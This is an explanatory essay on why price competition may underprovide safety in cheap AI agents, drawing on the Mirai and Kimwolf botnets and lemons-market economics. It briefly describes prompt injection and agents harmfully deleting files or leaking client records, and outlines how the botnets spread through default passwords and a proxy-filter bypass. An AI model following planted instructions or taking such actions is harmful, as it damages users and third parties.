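# Price competition and safety in low-cost AI agents: what connected devices show

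## Why a market may sell too little safety

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions for a user, such as running code, sending messages or buying things. Many are cheap agents, which are free or cost little per task, usually because they run on a small model, a discounted one, or an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download and run. One example is a free program that reads someone's email, writes the replies and sends them. An embedded model is an AI model inside a physical product or another program, such as a talking toy that passes a child's questions to a chatbot. The model either runs on the device or answers over the internet.

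Cheap agents and embedded models resemble an older kind of product, connected devices. Also called Internet of Things or IoT devices, these are cameras, routers, television boxes, toys and similar goods that connect to the internet. Makers sold them for years with poor security, and much of the damage fell on people who had never bought one. An attacker who hijacks enough devices controls a botnet, and can use it for a DDoS (distributed denial of service) attack, in which many machines flood a target with traffic until it fails. The Mirai botnet of 2016 is a well-known case. Economists had an account of why this sort of thing happens well before cameras were connected to the internet, and most of it, though not all, also applies to cheap agents and embedded models.

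Safety costs money to build, and buyers mostly cannot see it. A maker who spends on it has to charge more for a product that looks just like its rival's, and so loses sales. Some of the harm from an unsafe product also falls on people who took no part in the sale, so even a fully informed buyer would not pay to prevent all of it. These two problems involve different calculations, so it helps to work through them separately.

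### Harm that falls on strangers

An externality is a cost that falls on someone who is neither buyer nor seller and that the price leaves out. Some invented numbers show how much difference it can make. Suppose that a maker spends s dollars per unit on safety, and that the chance of a breach over the product's life is

p(s) = 0.2/(1 + s).

With no spending the chance is 20%, and each further dollar helps less than the one before. Each breach does $500 of harm, counting everyone it hurts. The cost to everyone together is the safety spending plus the expected harm:

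s + 500 × 0.2/(1 + s) = s + 100/(1 + s).

This sum is smallest where its slope is zero:

1 − 100/(1 + s)² = 0, so (1 + s)² = 100, and s = 9.

When safety spending is $9 a unit, the chance of a breach is 2% and the expected harm is $10, so spending and expected harm total $19. At that level, one more dollar of spending would prevent exactly one dollar of harm, counting everyone affected. Underinvestment means spending less than $9 a unit.

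If the maker bears only a fraction f of the harm, through lawsuits, refunds or lost sales, it minimises s + 100f/(1 + s), which gives (1 + s)² = 100f, or s = 10√f − 1. A maker who bears 4% of the harm spends 10 × 0.2 − 1 = $1. At 1% or less, the formula gives zero or a negative number, so the maker spends nothing.

| Share of harm the maker bears | Safety spending per unit | Chance of a breach | Expected harm | Total cost to everyone |
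|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9.00 | 2% | $10.00 | $19.00 |
| 40% | $5.32 | 3.2% | $15.81 | $21.14 |
| 4% | $1.00 | 10% | $50.00 | $51.00 |
| 1% or less | $0 | 20% | $100.00 | $100.00 |

The maker in the 4% row has a financial reason to stop after spending one dollar on safety. A second dollar would cut expected harm by nearly $17, from $50 to about $33, but the maker would save only 67 cents.

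The $500 is the least certain of these numbers for an agent, because the harm depends on what the agent can reach. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) models a firm whose breach losses grow with the access and authority it gives an AI system, assuming the firm's internal controls have not kept up. A Cloud Security Alliance survey that Choi cites found that 74% of organisations give agents more privileges than they need. If wider access raised the harm per breach to $2,000, the best level of spending in the example would rise from $9 to $19. A maker who bore 1% of the harm would raise its spending from nothing to $1.

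### Quality that buyers cannot see

An information asymmetry is a situation in which the seller knows the quality of a product and the buyer cannot check it. To look at it alone, set the strangers aside and suppose that an insecure product hurts only its owner. A secure product costs $34 to make and is worth $40 to buyers. An insecure one costs $20 and is worth $22. If buyers could tell them apart, both could sell, and the secure one would create more value, $6 a unit against $2. But they cannot, and each kind makes up half of what is on sale, so the most a buyer will pay is the average:

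½ × $40 + ½ × $22 = $31.

That is $3 less than the secure product costs to make, so its maker leaves the market. Once buyers notice that only insecure products remain, the price drops to $22 or below.

A higher share of secure products would help for a while. Buyers would pay $34 if two thirds of the market were secure. But any maker could then switch to the insecure design, save $14 a unit and still charge the same price.

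Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American word for a bad car. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, analysed it using a used-car example with an even worse outcome. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and each car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times that to a buyer. At any price p up to 2, only owners who value their cars below p will sell. The average quality on offer is therefore p/2, which buyers value at three quarters of p. Since this is less than the price, no cars are sold, although buyers value every car more than its owner does. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), explaining that year's economics prize, called the article probably the most important single contribution to the literature on the economics of information.

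Akerlof described protections that can keep such a market from collapsing. Guarantees shift the risk to the seller, brand names give disappointed buyers a way to retaliate, and licensing certifies skill. These protections work less well for a free AI agent, because a guarantee is worth only what the seller can pay, and a brand name protects buyers only if the seller needs them to come back.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people choose among AI systems of hidden quality. The 330 participants were paid for correct answers on skin cancer images, loan applications and hotel reviews. In each of 30 rounds, they could answer alone or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones ("lemons") 15%, and the pool held three, six or nine lemons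 depending on the group. Participants who saw no quality information used the AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common.

Showing an accuracy score helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, even though a third of the lemons also scored well. Even participants with full information, who could identify the good systems, delegated only about 58% of their decisions and earned around 20% less than they would have by delegating every decision. The experiment covers only the buyer's side of the problem. Prices were fixed, sellers could not leave, and a wrong answer harmed only the participant.

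### From used cars to computer security

Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) brought the two strands together in computing, arguing that insecurity owes at least as much to perverse incentives as to technical weakness. Its evidence came from cash machines. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, and almost never could. Banks in those countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. Security spending is therefore an imperfect measure of effort. The level of fraud depended on whether the party able to prevent the losses also paid for them.

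Anderson took the externality argument from the economist Hal Varian, who had written about a wave of DDoS attacks in early 2000. Varian observed that people might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect their own computers, but would hardly spend $1 to stop those computers from attacking Amazon or Microsoft. Anderson used the lemons argument to explain why bad security products drove out good ones. He added that software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, so pure price competition pushes revenue towards zero. This point fits AI models rather well. Where being first also wins the market, it is rational to ship early and fix the product later.

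A research field followed, and in *Security Economics* Anderson recalled working with Varian at Berkeley and then helping to organise its first workshop in June 2002. Anderson and Moore reviewed the field's results for the journal *Science* in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006). They compared insecure machines on the internet to air pollution, because the people who connect them do not bear the full consequences, and they described the software market as a market for lemons.

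They also noticed that vendors often do not know how secure their own software is. This matters because the market collapse Akerlof described requires sellers to know more than buyers. If both are equally uninformed, products go on trading at their average value. But a maker still knows how much it spent on testing, and buyers have no reason to pay for effort they cannot observe. Careful makers may therefore stay in the market without having any reason to stay careful.

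McFadden, Wood and colleagues (2019) applied the same reasoning to connected devices in *The economics of the security of consumer-grade IoT products and services*, a study for the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation. They concluded that weak device security has economic causes. Buyers could not recognise a secure product, so they did not reward its maker. When someone broke into a house through a connected lock, the owner suffered and the manufacturer typically did not. A hijacked device could also attack third parties, whose losses nobody took into account. Economists have since begun to build formal models of AI firms, for example in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026).

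The premise that buyers cannot see a product's safety seems sound for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring, and that even policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test their systems. A person choosing a free email assistant knows even less. Whether the cheaper product is also less safe is a separate question that requires tests of actual models.

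### Why the two failures need different cures

Suppose that a label shows every buyer the exact chance of a breach. In the lemons example, buyers will then pay up to $40 for the secure product, and its maker returns to the market. In the externality example, the result depends on who gets hurt. If $20 of the $500 loss falls on the owner and $480 on strangers, a fully informed buyer cares about only 4% of the harm and will pay for $1 of safety. Raising safety spending from $1 to $9 would save that buyer $1.60 in expected losses but add $8 to the price, so the buyer picks the less safe product even after reading the label correctly.

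If the owner instead bears 40% of the harm, informed buyers will pay for $5.32 of safety, and the total cost to everyone is $21.14, not far above the minimum of $19. Labels can therefore help a lot when a product mainly endangers its owner, but very little when it mainly endangers other people. For AI agents, the most useful number to know is probably the share of an agent's harm that falls on its user.

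*Understanding Cyber Market Failures* (Healey, Kaplan and McNeill, 2025) matches remedies to market failures. For buyers who cannot judge quality, it lists labels, breach notification and penalties for false security claims. For harm to outsiders, it lists financial incentives and liability, since terms of service usually waive the software company's responsibility. Liability can in principle address both failures if the maker owes compensation to both buyers and outsiders and has the money to pay. A duty to compensate only outsiders would not help buyers identify which product protects them.

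### When an externality is not a market failure

Some economists reject the inference that a market has failed because strangers get hurt. Dourado (2012), in *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?*, a working paper for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, called that inference "a colossal error". By Dourado's definition, a market has failed only if people miss a possible trade that would make someone better off and nobody worse off, and many externalities involve no such trade.

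Externalities do not always cause underinvestment. Sometimes the parties bargain. For 20 years economists cited beekeeping and apple growing as a textbook case of unpaid benefits, until Steven Cheung talked to beekeepers and growers and learned that growers routinely pay for pollination. Sometimes a business takes the effects into account, as when a bar owner picks the smoking rule that suits the customers. Informal norms can also lead people to consider their effects on others. And some externalities are large in total but don't affect whether another dollar of spending is worthwhile. Suppose that engineers knew of only one precaution, which cost $1 and halved the risk of a breach from 20% to 10%. The 4% maker would buy it. Strangers would still suffer $48 of expected harm per unit, but there would be no underinvestment, because further spending could not reduce the risk.

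Dourado applied this to botnets and judged that the market was handling them fairly efficiently. Internet providers used informal contacts to press one another to deal with infected customers, and targets could protect themselves by moving to large hosts. A Georgian newspaper under DDoS attack during the 2008 war with Russia moved to Google's Blogger service. The move cost far less than training the world's computer users to avoid infection would have.

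The logic is right, and it puts the burden of proof in a sensible place, but Dourado's verdict on botnets is less convincing. Dourado wrote more than four years before Mirai, and compared sheltering the victim with training users. Manufacturers could also design connected devices more safely, and including that option may change the result. Bargaining is also hopeless when hundreds of thousands of owners do not know that their devices are attacking anyone. The Mercatus Center itself accepted in a policy brief that some externalities are market failures. Its example was a chemical plant that emits a colourless, odourless gas that can cause cancer, which seems closer to a hijacked camera than the beehives do.

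As proof that a market sells too little safety, Dourado asked for particular precautions that are cost-effective but not widely used. Meeting that standard means naming a precaution, its cost per unit and the harm it prevents for everyone, then showing that makers leave it out and that nobody else could prevent the same harm more cheaply. In the worked example, $8 of extra spending prevents $40 of harm. That would easily meet the standard if the breach curve had been measured, but it is made up. Such measurements are scarce. Healey and colleagues, who favour better-targeted regulation, concede that the literature on cyber market failures consists mostly of anecdotes and examples.

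### Attackers and an agent's own conduct

Nearly all of this history concerns security, meaning protection against someone who wants to do harm. A camera joins a DDoS attack only after an attacker takes it over. Agents can also be taken over, in a new way called prompt injection. An outsider plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them.

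An agent can also do damage without an attacker. It may delete the wrong files, send a client's records to a stranger, or place the same mistaken order with a supplier forty times. Bengio and colleagues class reliability problems and loss of control as malfunctions, separately from malicious use. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, make a related distinction between access control, which determines what data a system may read, and action control, which determines what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. A system can therefore pass every access check and still take a harmful action.

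The incentive argument also applies to unsafe conduct, because the algebra is the same if p(s) is the chance of a harmful action. *Some Simple Economics of AGI (2026)* describes an unpriced externality of this kind, in which firms and individuals keep the savings from deploying agents whose work nobody has verified, while the costs fall on others or arrive later.

The device record is a much poorer guide to agents' conduct. An agent's mistakes often harm its own user first, and the user tends to notice problems such as missing files. Buyers therefore have a private reason to care, which owners of hijacked cameras mostly lacked, so the market may do better on conduct than it did on device security. Market failure is also harder to show. Critics of device makers could point to a cheap and familiar precaution that the makers had left out, such as a unique password for each unit. There is no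 such simple fix for an agent's judgement, and Bengio and colleagues found that existing technical safeguards do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts. Some unsafe conduct may therefore occur because developers do not yet know how to prevent it.

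## The Mirai botnet of 2016

Mirai was a malicious program that took over cameras, video recorders and home routers and used them for DDoS attacks. It is probably the best-measured case of insecure connected devices harming strangers, because universities and companies, including some that had defended its targets, pooled their records. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) covers its activity from 1 August 2016 to 28 February 2017. Other researchers later estimated what Mirai cost the devices' owners and tested ways to remove it.

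### How it spread

Mirai at first spread through the many devices that accepted remote logins over Telnet, an old protocol for controlling a machine by typed commands. Their makers had shipped every unit with the same username and password, so Mirai could log in without exploiting a hidden flaw. Mirai's author published the source code on a hacking forum on 30 September 2016, and Antonakakis and colleagues used it to reconstruct how the malware worked.

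1. An infected device sent connection requests to random internet addresses, on the two ports where Telnet usually listens. It did not wait for one answer before sending the next request, so even a feeble device could cover a lot of ground.
2. When another device answered, the program tried ten username and password pairs, picked at random from a list of 62.
3. If a pair worked, the program sent the device's address and password to a report server.
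4. A separate program, the loader, logged in to the new device, checked what kind of system it was, and installed the matching version of Mirai.
5. The new copy deleted its own file, disguised its name and killed any rival malware. It then waited for orders from a command server, while scanning for more victims.

If a device accepted only one pair on the list, and all pairs were equally likely to come up, a single visit had about a one in six chance of success. That was enough, because another infected device would soon try again. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) infected seven devices in a laboratory, restarted them and put them back on the internet. Restarting removed Mirai, which ran only in memory, but most of the devices caught it again within an hour. The exception was a camera that stayed clean for 48 hours because its Telnet service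 refused all logins for 30 minutes after a failed attempt.

### Which devices, and why owners noticed nothing

Some passwords on the list were specific enough to identify a manufacturer. These included passwords for cameras from Dahua and Samsung, printers from Panasonic and Xerox, and routers from ZTE. A password list shows only what the attacker hoped to infect, so Antonakakis and colleagues also looked up infected addresses in Censys, a service that scans the internet and stores the text that devices send back. They could identify the device behind 31.5% of these responses. Most of the identified devices were cameras, video recorders and home routers, and the most common manufacturers were Dahua, Huawei, ZTE, Cisco, ZyXEL and MikroTik.

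Owners had little sign that their devices were infected. A hijacked camera still worked as a camera, and most infected devices scanned at an estimated rate below 250 bytes a second, a tiny amount of traffic for a broadband line. Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers cybercrime on the blog Krebs on Security, told readers that there was no simple way to tell whether a device had been compromised.

### Measuring the botnet

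The main instrument was a "network telescope", a block of 4.7 million internet addresses whose incoming traffic was recorded. Mirai's requests were easy to identify because each contained a normally random number that Mirai set equal to the address it was contacting. A random number would match the address about once in four billion requests. The telescope recorded 116.2 billion requests with this match, from 55.4 million addresses.

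Internet providers often reassign addresses, so 55.4 million greatly overstates the number of devices. The researchers instead counted the machines that were scanning at the start of each hour. They combined these counts with 1,028 samples of the malware, records of the domain names its operators used, and attack logs from Google, Dyn and Akamai, a company that protects websites from DDoS attacks. Akamai also ran a program that imitated an infected device and recorded the commands it received.

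In the first minute of the outbreak, 834 devices began scanning. After ten minutes there were about 11,000, and after 20 hours about 64,500. The number doubled roughly every 75 minutes, which is slow compared with earlier worms such as Blaster, which doubled every nine minutes in 2003. Through September 2016 the botnet held between 200,000 and 300,000 devices. It peaked at about 600,000 at the end of November and had shrunk to about 100,000 by the end of February.

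The peak had a different cause from the earlier growth. After the source code came out, copycats built their own versions. Better passwords would not have stopped the version behind the peak, because it exploited a software flaw in the system that internet providers use to manage customers' routers.

### Krebs, OVH and Dyn

Mirai's operators launched at least 15,194 attacks between late September 2016 and February 2017, many of them on game servers. The three best-known attacks came before the November peak.

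On 21 September, traffic at 623 gigabits per second hit the blog Krebs on Security. The blog had suffered 269 DDoS attacks since 2012, and this one was 35 times the size of the average one. Akamai supplied a sample of the attacking addresses, and 96.4% of them matched addresses that the telescope had recorded scanning with Mirai's fingerprint.

The hosting company OVH was attacked a few days earlier. OVH, which did not take part in the joint study, reported that the traffic reached 1 terabit per second and came from 145,000 devices. Bursztein, a co-author of the study, found in the retrospective *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* that the device count was consistent with the team's data but the volume was much higher than in other Mirai attacks.

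Dyn ran part of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. When Mirai attacked it on 21 October, many people could not reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit or Twitter. Dyn gave the researchers 107,464 attacking addresses, of which 71% matched Mirai scanners, so other machines may also have taken part. The researchers published no traffic volume for this attack. The same operators were attacking PlayStation, Xbox and other gaming servers that day, and some of the Dyn machines they hit handled PlayStation's names. The researchers concluded that the real target was probably gaming rather than Dyn's other customers.

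### Who paid

Four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated what the attack on Krebs cost the people whose devices carried it out. For their study, rIoT, they bought a range of devices and managed to infect two, a Samsung camera and a Dreambox video recorder. According to The Register's *Mirai botnet cost you $13.50 per infected thing, say boffins* (2018), infection raised the recorder's electricity use by less than 1% and the camera's by more than 13%. The extra traffic was about 3 megabytes in half an hour for the recorder and 6 for the camera on a wired connection. The team built a cost model from these measurements and applied it to 24,000 attacking devices, which gave a total of $323,973.75, or about $13.50 per device.

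Nearly all of the $13.50 is the assumed price of bandwidth. As Krebs on Security (2018) pointed out, most customers pay a flat rate and would never see a charge, so $13.50 is probably too high. The researchers accepted that the cost might never appear on a bill, but argued that internet providers would eventually pass it on to everyone. The figure of 24,000 devices is also uncertain. It comes from an interview with one of Mirai's convicted authors and implies that each device sent about 26 megabits per second at the peak, a lot for a home upload line in 2016. If more devices took part, each owner's share of the traffic was smaller.

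The losses from the attacks were much larger. Akamai had been protecting Krebs for free, but it stopped during the attack and later estimated that continuing would have cost millions of dollars. Dyn's customers also lost money. When it announced a guilty plea over the October attacks, the US Department of Justice (2020) reported that several organisations had lost advertising revenue and had to pay for repairs. Sony estimated that it lost about $2.7 million in net revenue.

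Hangzhou Xiongmai had the most public trouble of any device maker. The Chinese company sold circuit boards and software to other firms, which put them in cameras and recorders under their own brands. After the Dyn attack, it announced a recall and threatened to sue its critics (Krebs on Security, 2016). Accounts of the recall's size differ. Threatpost's *Chinese Manufacturer Recalls IOT Gear Following Dyn DDoS* put it at millions of cameras. The company told Reuters the figure was up to 10,000, which Toh (2016) also reported in *Chinese Firm Recalls Up to 10,000 Webcams After Friday's Major Hack*. The lower figure seems safer to use.

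| Party | Cost | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer of the attack on Krebs | A few hundred dollars | Interview with a convicted author of Mirai |
| Owners of the attacking devices | About $13.50 each, $324,000 in all | Laboratory measurements and assumed bandwidth prices |
| Akamai | Millions, had it continued | Company's estimate |
| Sony, October attacks | About $2.7 million | Company's estimate |
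| Xiongmai | Recall of up to 10,000 webcams | Company's announcement |

If recalling each camera cost Xiongmai $50, which is a guess and probably too high, recalling 10,000 would cost $500,000. That is less than a fifth of Sony's loss alone, and only one supplier bore the cost.

These figures fit the externality argument fairly well. If "millions" for Akamai meant $3 million, the owners bore about a tenth of the total. In the previous section's invented example, a fully informed buyer who bears a tenth of the harm will pay for $2.16 of safety when the best level is $9. Real buyers were not fully informed, and many saw no loss, so their willingness to pay was presumably closer to zero.

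There are reliable measurements of the botnet's size, the traffic that hit Krebs and the behaviour of the two laboratory devices. The victims estimated their own losses, and Akamai's estimate is for a cost it chose not to incur. The claim that makers left out security because others would pay is an inference that none of these numbers can confirm.

### Who cleaned up

Çetin and colleagues found that over 87% of infected addresses belonged to consumer broadband networks, so removing Mirai from people's homes was left to internet providers and their customers. Neither the device makers nor the victims of the attacks were well placed to do this. Some providers seem to have acted early. The number of infected devices on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 98.5% between September 2016 and February 2017. Deutsche Telekom could quickly repair the routers that the November version had knocked offline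 because they already had an automatic update system.

Çetin and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with a European internet provider that had several million customers. Between November 2017 and April 2018 they assigned customers with Mirai infections to one of three groups. The provider put 40 customers in quarantine, where they could open only 41 approved websites and saw a page explaining how to remove the infection. Another 40 got the same advice by email. The remaining 43 heard nothing for 14 days. The researchers counted a customer as clean only if no sign of Mirai appeared for a further 21 days.

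| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Quarantine clearly worked, while email made no detectable difference. The bottom row is surprising. Some of those customers had probably just restarted the device, but in the laboratory most devices were reinfected within an hour of a restart. The researchers also followed 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier, and only 5% showed another infection in the next five months. They looked for an explanation and reported that they had not found one.

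Interviews with 76 customers did not clear this up. Many had disconnected a camera or recorder, and one said they had thrown the device away. About a third of quarantined customers mentioned in messages to the provider that they had run antivirus software on their computers, which has no effect on a camera.

The burden of cleaning up also fell on internet providers and their customers, who had not made the devices. About half of the quarantined customers in the experiment phoned the help desk, compared with 3 of the 40 who got an email. Of the 97 customers in the earlier group, 18 said they could not work, 13 complained about the disruption and 5 threatened to cancel their contracts. A provider that quarantines people pays for those calls and risks losing those customers, while most of the benefit goes to future attack targets like Krebs or Dyn. Providers therefore have a weak incentive to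 act, as device makers do. The provider in the study also owned a cheaper broadband brand and did not quarantine that brand's customers.

Çetin and colleagues therefore doubted that quarantine would spread widely. In slides for a later study, *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware*, Noroozian also described quarantine as effective but costly.

### Nine manufacturers

Mirai was still infecting many devices in 2020. In *Superspreaders*, Rodríguez, Noroozian and colleagues (2021) worked with the Dutch government to find out which makers a regulator should talk to first. For two months they monitored a block of unused internet addresses for traffic with Mirai's fingerprint. They immediately connected back to each infected address and collected the login page or text the device returned. By labelling about 4,100 distinct pages and texts by hand, they identified 31,950 devices, about half of the sample.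 These devices were in 68 countries and came from 70 makers.

Nine makers accounted for about 42% of all infections and the other 61 for about 9%. The remaining infections had no identifiable maker. Among the infections that the researchers could attribute, Hikvision had 28% and Avtech 25%, followed by MikroTik and Xiongmai with 7% each. The makers were much the same from country to country, and Hikvision devices were infected in 54 of the 68 countries.

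These are shares of infections, not infection rates, because the study did not divide by sales. A company that sells many cameras will have many infected ones, even if its cameras are no worse than anyone else's. A government can use the ranking to decide which companies to contact, but it doesn't show which were most careless.

The researchers also checked what help the 70 makers offered. About 53% offered software or firmware downloads, 43% explained how to change the password, and 26% gave advice on protecting the device from attack. A third offered none of these. Hikvision and Avtech were at the top of the list even though both offered downloads, which help only owners who know to look for them.

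Concentration among manufacturers also weakens the objection that bargaining would involve too many parties, since Sony could negotiate with nine manufacturers even though it couldn't negotiate with millions of camera owners. Even so, a company that paid Hikvision to improve its cameras would be protecting every other website for free, and few companies know in advance that they will be the next target.

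### Was price competition the cause?

Perhaps the makers just didn't know about the risk or didn't think about it. This explanation is simpler than the economic one. Giving each camera its own password is inexpensive, so it is odd to blame fierce competition for leaving it out.

The industry as a whole can hardly claim that it didn't know about the risk. Someone had already used default passwords to build a botnet of 420,000 devices, known as Carna, and had published the results as an "Internet Census" for 2012. Xiongmai blamed customers for not changing their passwords, but its representative also told the Associated Press that the company had learned of the weakness in April 2015, according to Dark Reading's *Chinese Firm Defends Webcam Security After DDoS Attacks*. The company said it had issued a patch, yet it recalled the older devices only after the Dyn attack, a year and a half later,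 had caused public anger. The patch cost the company little, while a recall would have cost more and mostly helped people who were not its customers.

Knowledge also varied less than practice did. In *All Things Considered* (2019), Kumar and colleagues used scans of 83 million devices in 16 million homes and found that security differed between regions even for the same manufacturer. A company that ships safer settings to one region evidently knows how. (Older models or local providers' requirements may explain some of the difference.)

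The low cost of the fix also matters for Dourado's test for a market failure, which requires a particular precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The test can be applied very roughly to Mirai. Sony's $2.7 million, divided by the 107,464 addresses in Dyn's log, is about $25 per attacking address, for one victim on one day. Most vulnerable devices took no part. If one in fifty did, which is only a guess, the harm comes to 50 cents for each vulnerable device sold, and other victims and attacks would add to it.

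It is unclear whether a unique password costs less than that. Antonakakis and colleagues recommended randomised passwords but did not price them. The factory has to write a different password into each unit and print a matching label. Support costs might also rise, since the Berkeley researchers noted that shared passwords make setup and troubleshooting easier. Unique passwords also give only partial protection, because attackers can switch to software flaws, as they did that November. Still, a unique password seems more likely to cost a few cents or tens of cents than several dollars, and some useful protection seems to have needed only a software change, as in the camera that shut out guessers for 30 minutes. Several governments have since required better passwords by law.

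Makers seem to have neglected basic security because no one rewarded the effort, rather than because thin margins left them unable to afford it. Samsung, Panasonic and Xerox were on Mirai's password list, and Cisco was among the makers of infected devices. Synology and QNAP, which sell fairly expensive storage units, were among the nine makers in 2020. Buyers could not tell which devices were more secure, and the harm fell on others, so even a maker with comfortable margins gained almost nothing from better security. Carelessness is then partly a result of the incentives, because a company has little reason to pay attention to a problem that costs it nothing.

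If thin margins caused the insecurity, it should be concentrated in the cheapest products, and a buyer could avoid it by paying more. If the missing reward caused it, expensive products could be just as insecure, and the price of an AI agent would be a poor guide to its safety. Neither Antonakakis and colleagues nor Rodríguez and colleagues compared infection rates with retail prices, a comparison that would help decide between the two versions.

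## Cheap television boxes and the Kimwolf botnet, 2025–2026

The Kimwolf botnet took over about two million devices in the second half of 2025. About two thirds of them were unofficial Android television boxes, a product from the bottom of the device market. Its operators rented out the boxes' internet connections and used the boxes in some of the largest DDoS attacks on record. Peterson (2026), the US federal agent who led the Mirai investigation, swore in *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint* that Kimwolf builds on the code Mirai's author published in 2016.

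### What was wrong with the boxes

An unofficial Android television box is a small computer that plugs into a television and streams video, using a version of Android that Google has not approved. According to Krebs on Security (2026), third-party merchants sold these boxes through Amazon, Best Buy, Newegg and Walmart for $40 to $400, under many little-known brands. Advertisements often promised free access to video that normally requires a subscription. Many buyers presumably guessed that the video was pirated but had no reason to suspect that strangers would also be using their boxes.

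Many boxes arrived with software that relays other people's internet traffic through the owner's connection. For Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets*, researchers bought several of the models most common among infected devices and found this software already running. According to Krebs on Security (2026), more than a thousand models had such software installed at the factory. Other boxes could not play the promised video until the owner installed an unofficial app store, which came with malware. BadBox 2.0 is the name for both the box models sold with relay software and no real security and the botnet they form.

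Factories had also left the Android Debug Bridge switched on, a tool for controlling a device during manufacture and testing. On these boxes it accepted commands from any machine on the same network without a password. Benjamin Brundage, the student who founded Synthient, found it switched on in virtually every box he tested.

### Getting behind the router

A home router normally blocks connections that nobody inside the home requested, so an attacker on the internet should not be able to reach a box's debugging tool. Kimwolf's operators got around the router by using residential proxy networks, which rent out household internet connections.

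A customer of such a network sends a request to the proxy company, which passes it to a device in someone's home. The device forwards the request to a website, where it appears to come from an ordinary household visitor. Proxy companies get some of these connections by paying app developers to bundle relay software with games and other apps (Krebs on Security, 2025), and some come from botnets. The customers include criminals trying out stolen passwords, as well as businesses that collect web data for AI projects and do not want websites to block them.

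The relay software connects outwards from inside the home, so the router lets it through. Proxy companies are supposed to stop customers from using it to reach other devices in the home, and most had blocked the addresses that home networks use. But Brundage found that Kimwolf's operators could evade this filter with a domain name that pointed to one of the blocked addresses. They could then reach the debugging tool on the box or any other device there and install Kimwolf. A visitor whose phone carried a bundled relay app could expose the host's digital photo frame just by joining the Wi-Fi.

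The operators relied mainly on IPIDEA, by most accounts the largest residential proxy network. Synthient found that 67% of the Android devices in IPIDEA's pool accepted commands without a password. After one takedown of its control servers, Kimwolf grew back from almost nothing to two million devices within a couple of days.

Synthient warned 11 proxy companies on 17 December 2025, and IPIDEA closed the route on 28 December. IPIDEA blamed an old testing module, and Synthient reported that the company had no involvement with Kimwolf's operators. The quick repair is relevant to Dourado's test of whether anyone else could have prevented the harm more cheaply than the device maker. IPIDEA protected millions of boxes at once by changing its own software, so proxy companies probably bear some of the responsibility. But anyone who found another way into the home network could still control the boxes.

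### Who earned money

Kimwolf's operators sold DDoS attacks, but XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* found that the botnet mostly relayed traffic. Synthient saw the operators offering unlimited use of the hijacked connections for $1,400 a month. Maskify, a proxy seller that Synthient linked to Kimwolf, charged 30 cents a gigabyte, far less than its competitors. At that price, a box relaying ten gigabytes a month would bring in $36 a year, nearly the price of the cheapest boxes.

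Other businesses also earned money. Merchants and marketplaces had already done so when they sold the boxes. Synthient saw Kimwolf install ByteConnect, relay software distributed by the proxy company Plainproxies. Synthient inferred that the operators received a fee for each installation. Plainproxies did not respond. Some larger proxy companies mixed Kimwolf's connections into their own pools. Resi Rack, a hosting company in Utah, leased servers to a customer who used them for Kimwolf. Its co-founder told Krebs on Security that the company dealt with the problem as soon as it received a complaint.

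### Counting the devices

XLab, a Chinese security research group, took over one of the domain names that infected devices used to find their control servers, so many of them reported to XLab instead. On 4 December 2025 it counted 1,829,977 active internet addresses. A count of addresses can overstate the number of devices, as it did for Mirai, though this one is often cited as a device count. XLab's count also missed some devices, because it could see only part of the botnet and many boxes were switched off at any given time. XLab concluded that the true number of devices was above 1.8 million.

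Synthient saw about 12 million IP addresses a week but estimated that Kimwolf had infected just over two million devices. Either estimate is at least three times Mirai's peak of about 600,000.

XLab also concluded that the group behind Kimwolf ran Aisuru, an older botnet. According to Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the operators began with other connected devices in August 2024 and moved to television boxes around August 2025. The two botnets spread through the same scripts for a time and shared some devices, so it is often unclear which one launched an attack. Cloudflare, which protects websites from DDoS attacks, calls the pair Aisuru-Kimwolf.

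### Attack sizes over ten years

The largest attack linked to the pair reached 31.4 terabits per second and lasted 35 seconds. It occurred in November 2025, as The Hacker News (2026) reports. TechRadar's *The biggest DDoS attack ever has been detected* dates it to 19 December, but Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* gives that date as the start of a separate campaign, which came weeks after the record and peaked at 24 terabits per second.

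The table compares it with Mirai's largest attacks and some of the biggest in between, most of them taken from Cloudflare's *Famous DDoS attacks*. It leaves out the attack on Dyn, which has no reliable traffic figure.

| Date | Target | Peak (terabits per second) | Where the traffic came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Krebs on Security | 0.62 | Mirai |
| September 2016 | OVH | 1.0, by OVH's account | Mirai |
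| September 2017 | Google Cloud | 2.54 | 180,000 web servers tricked into replying to Google |
| February 2020 | An Amazon cloud customer | 2.3 | Misused directory servers |
| November 2021 | Microsoft Azure | 3.47 | About 10,000 sources |
| May 2025 | Krebs on Security | 6.3 | A new botnet of connected devices |
| July–September 2025 | Not named | 29.7 | Aisuru |
| November 2025 | Not named | 31.4 | Aisuru-Kimwolf |

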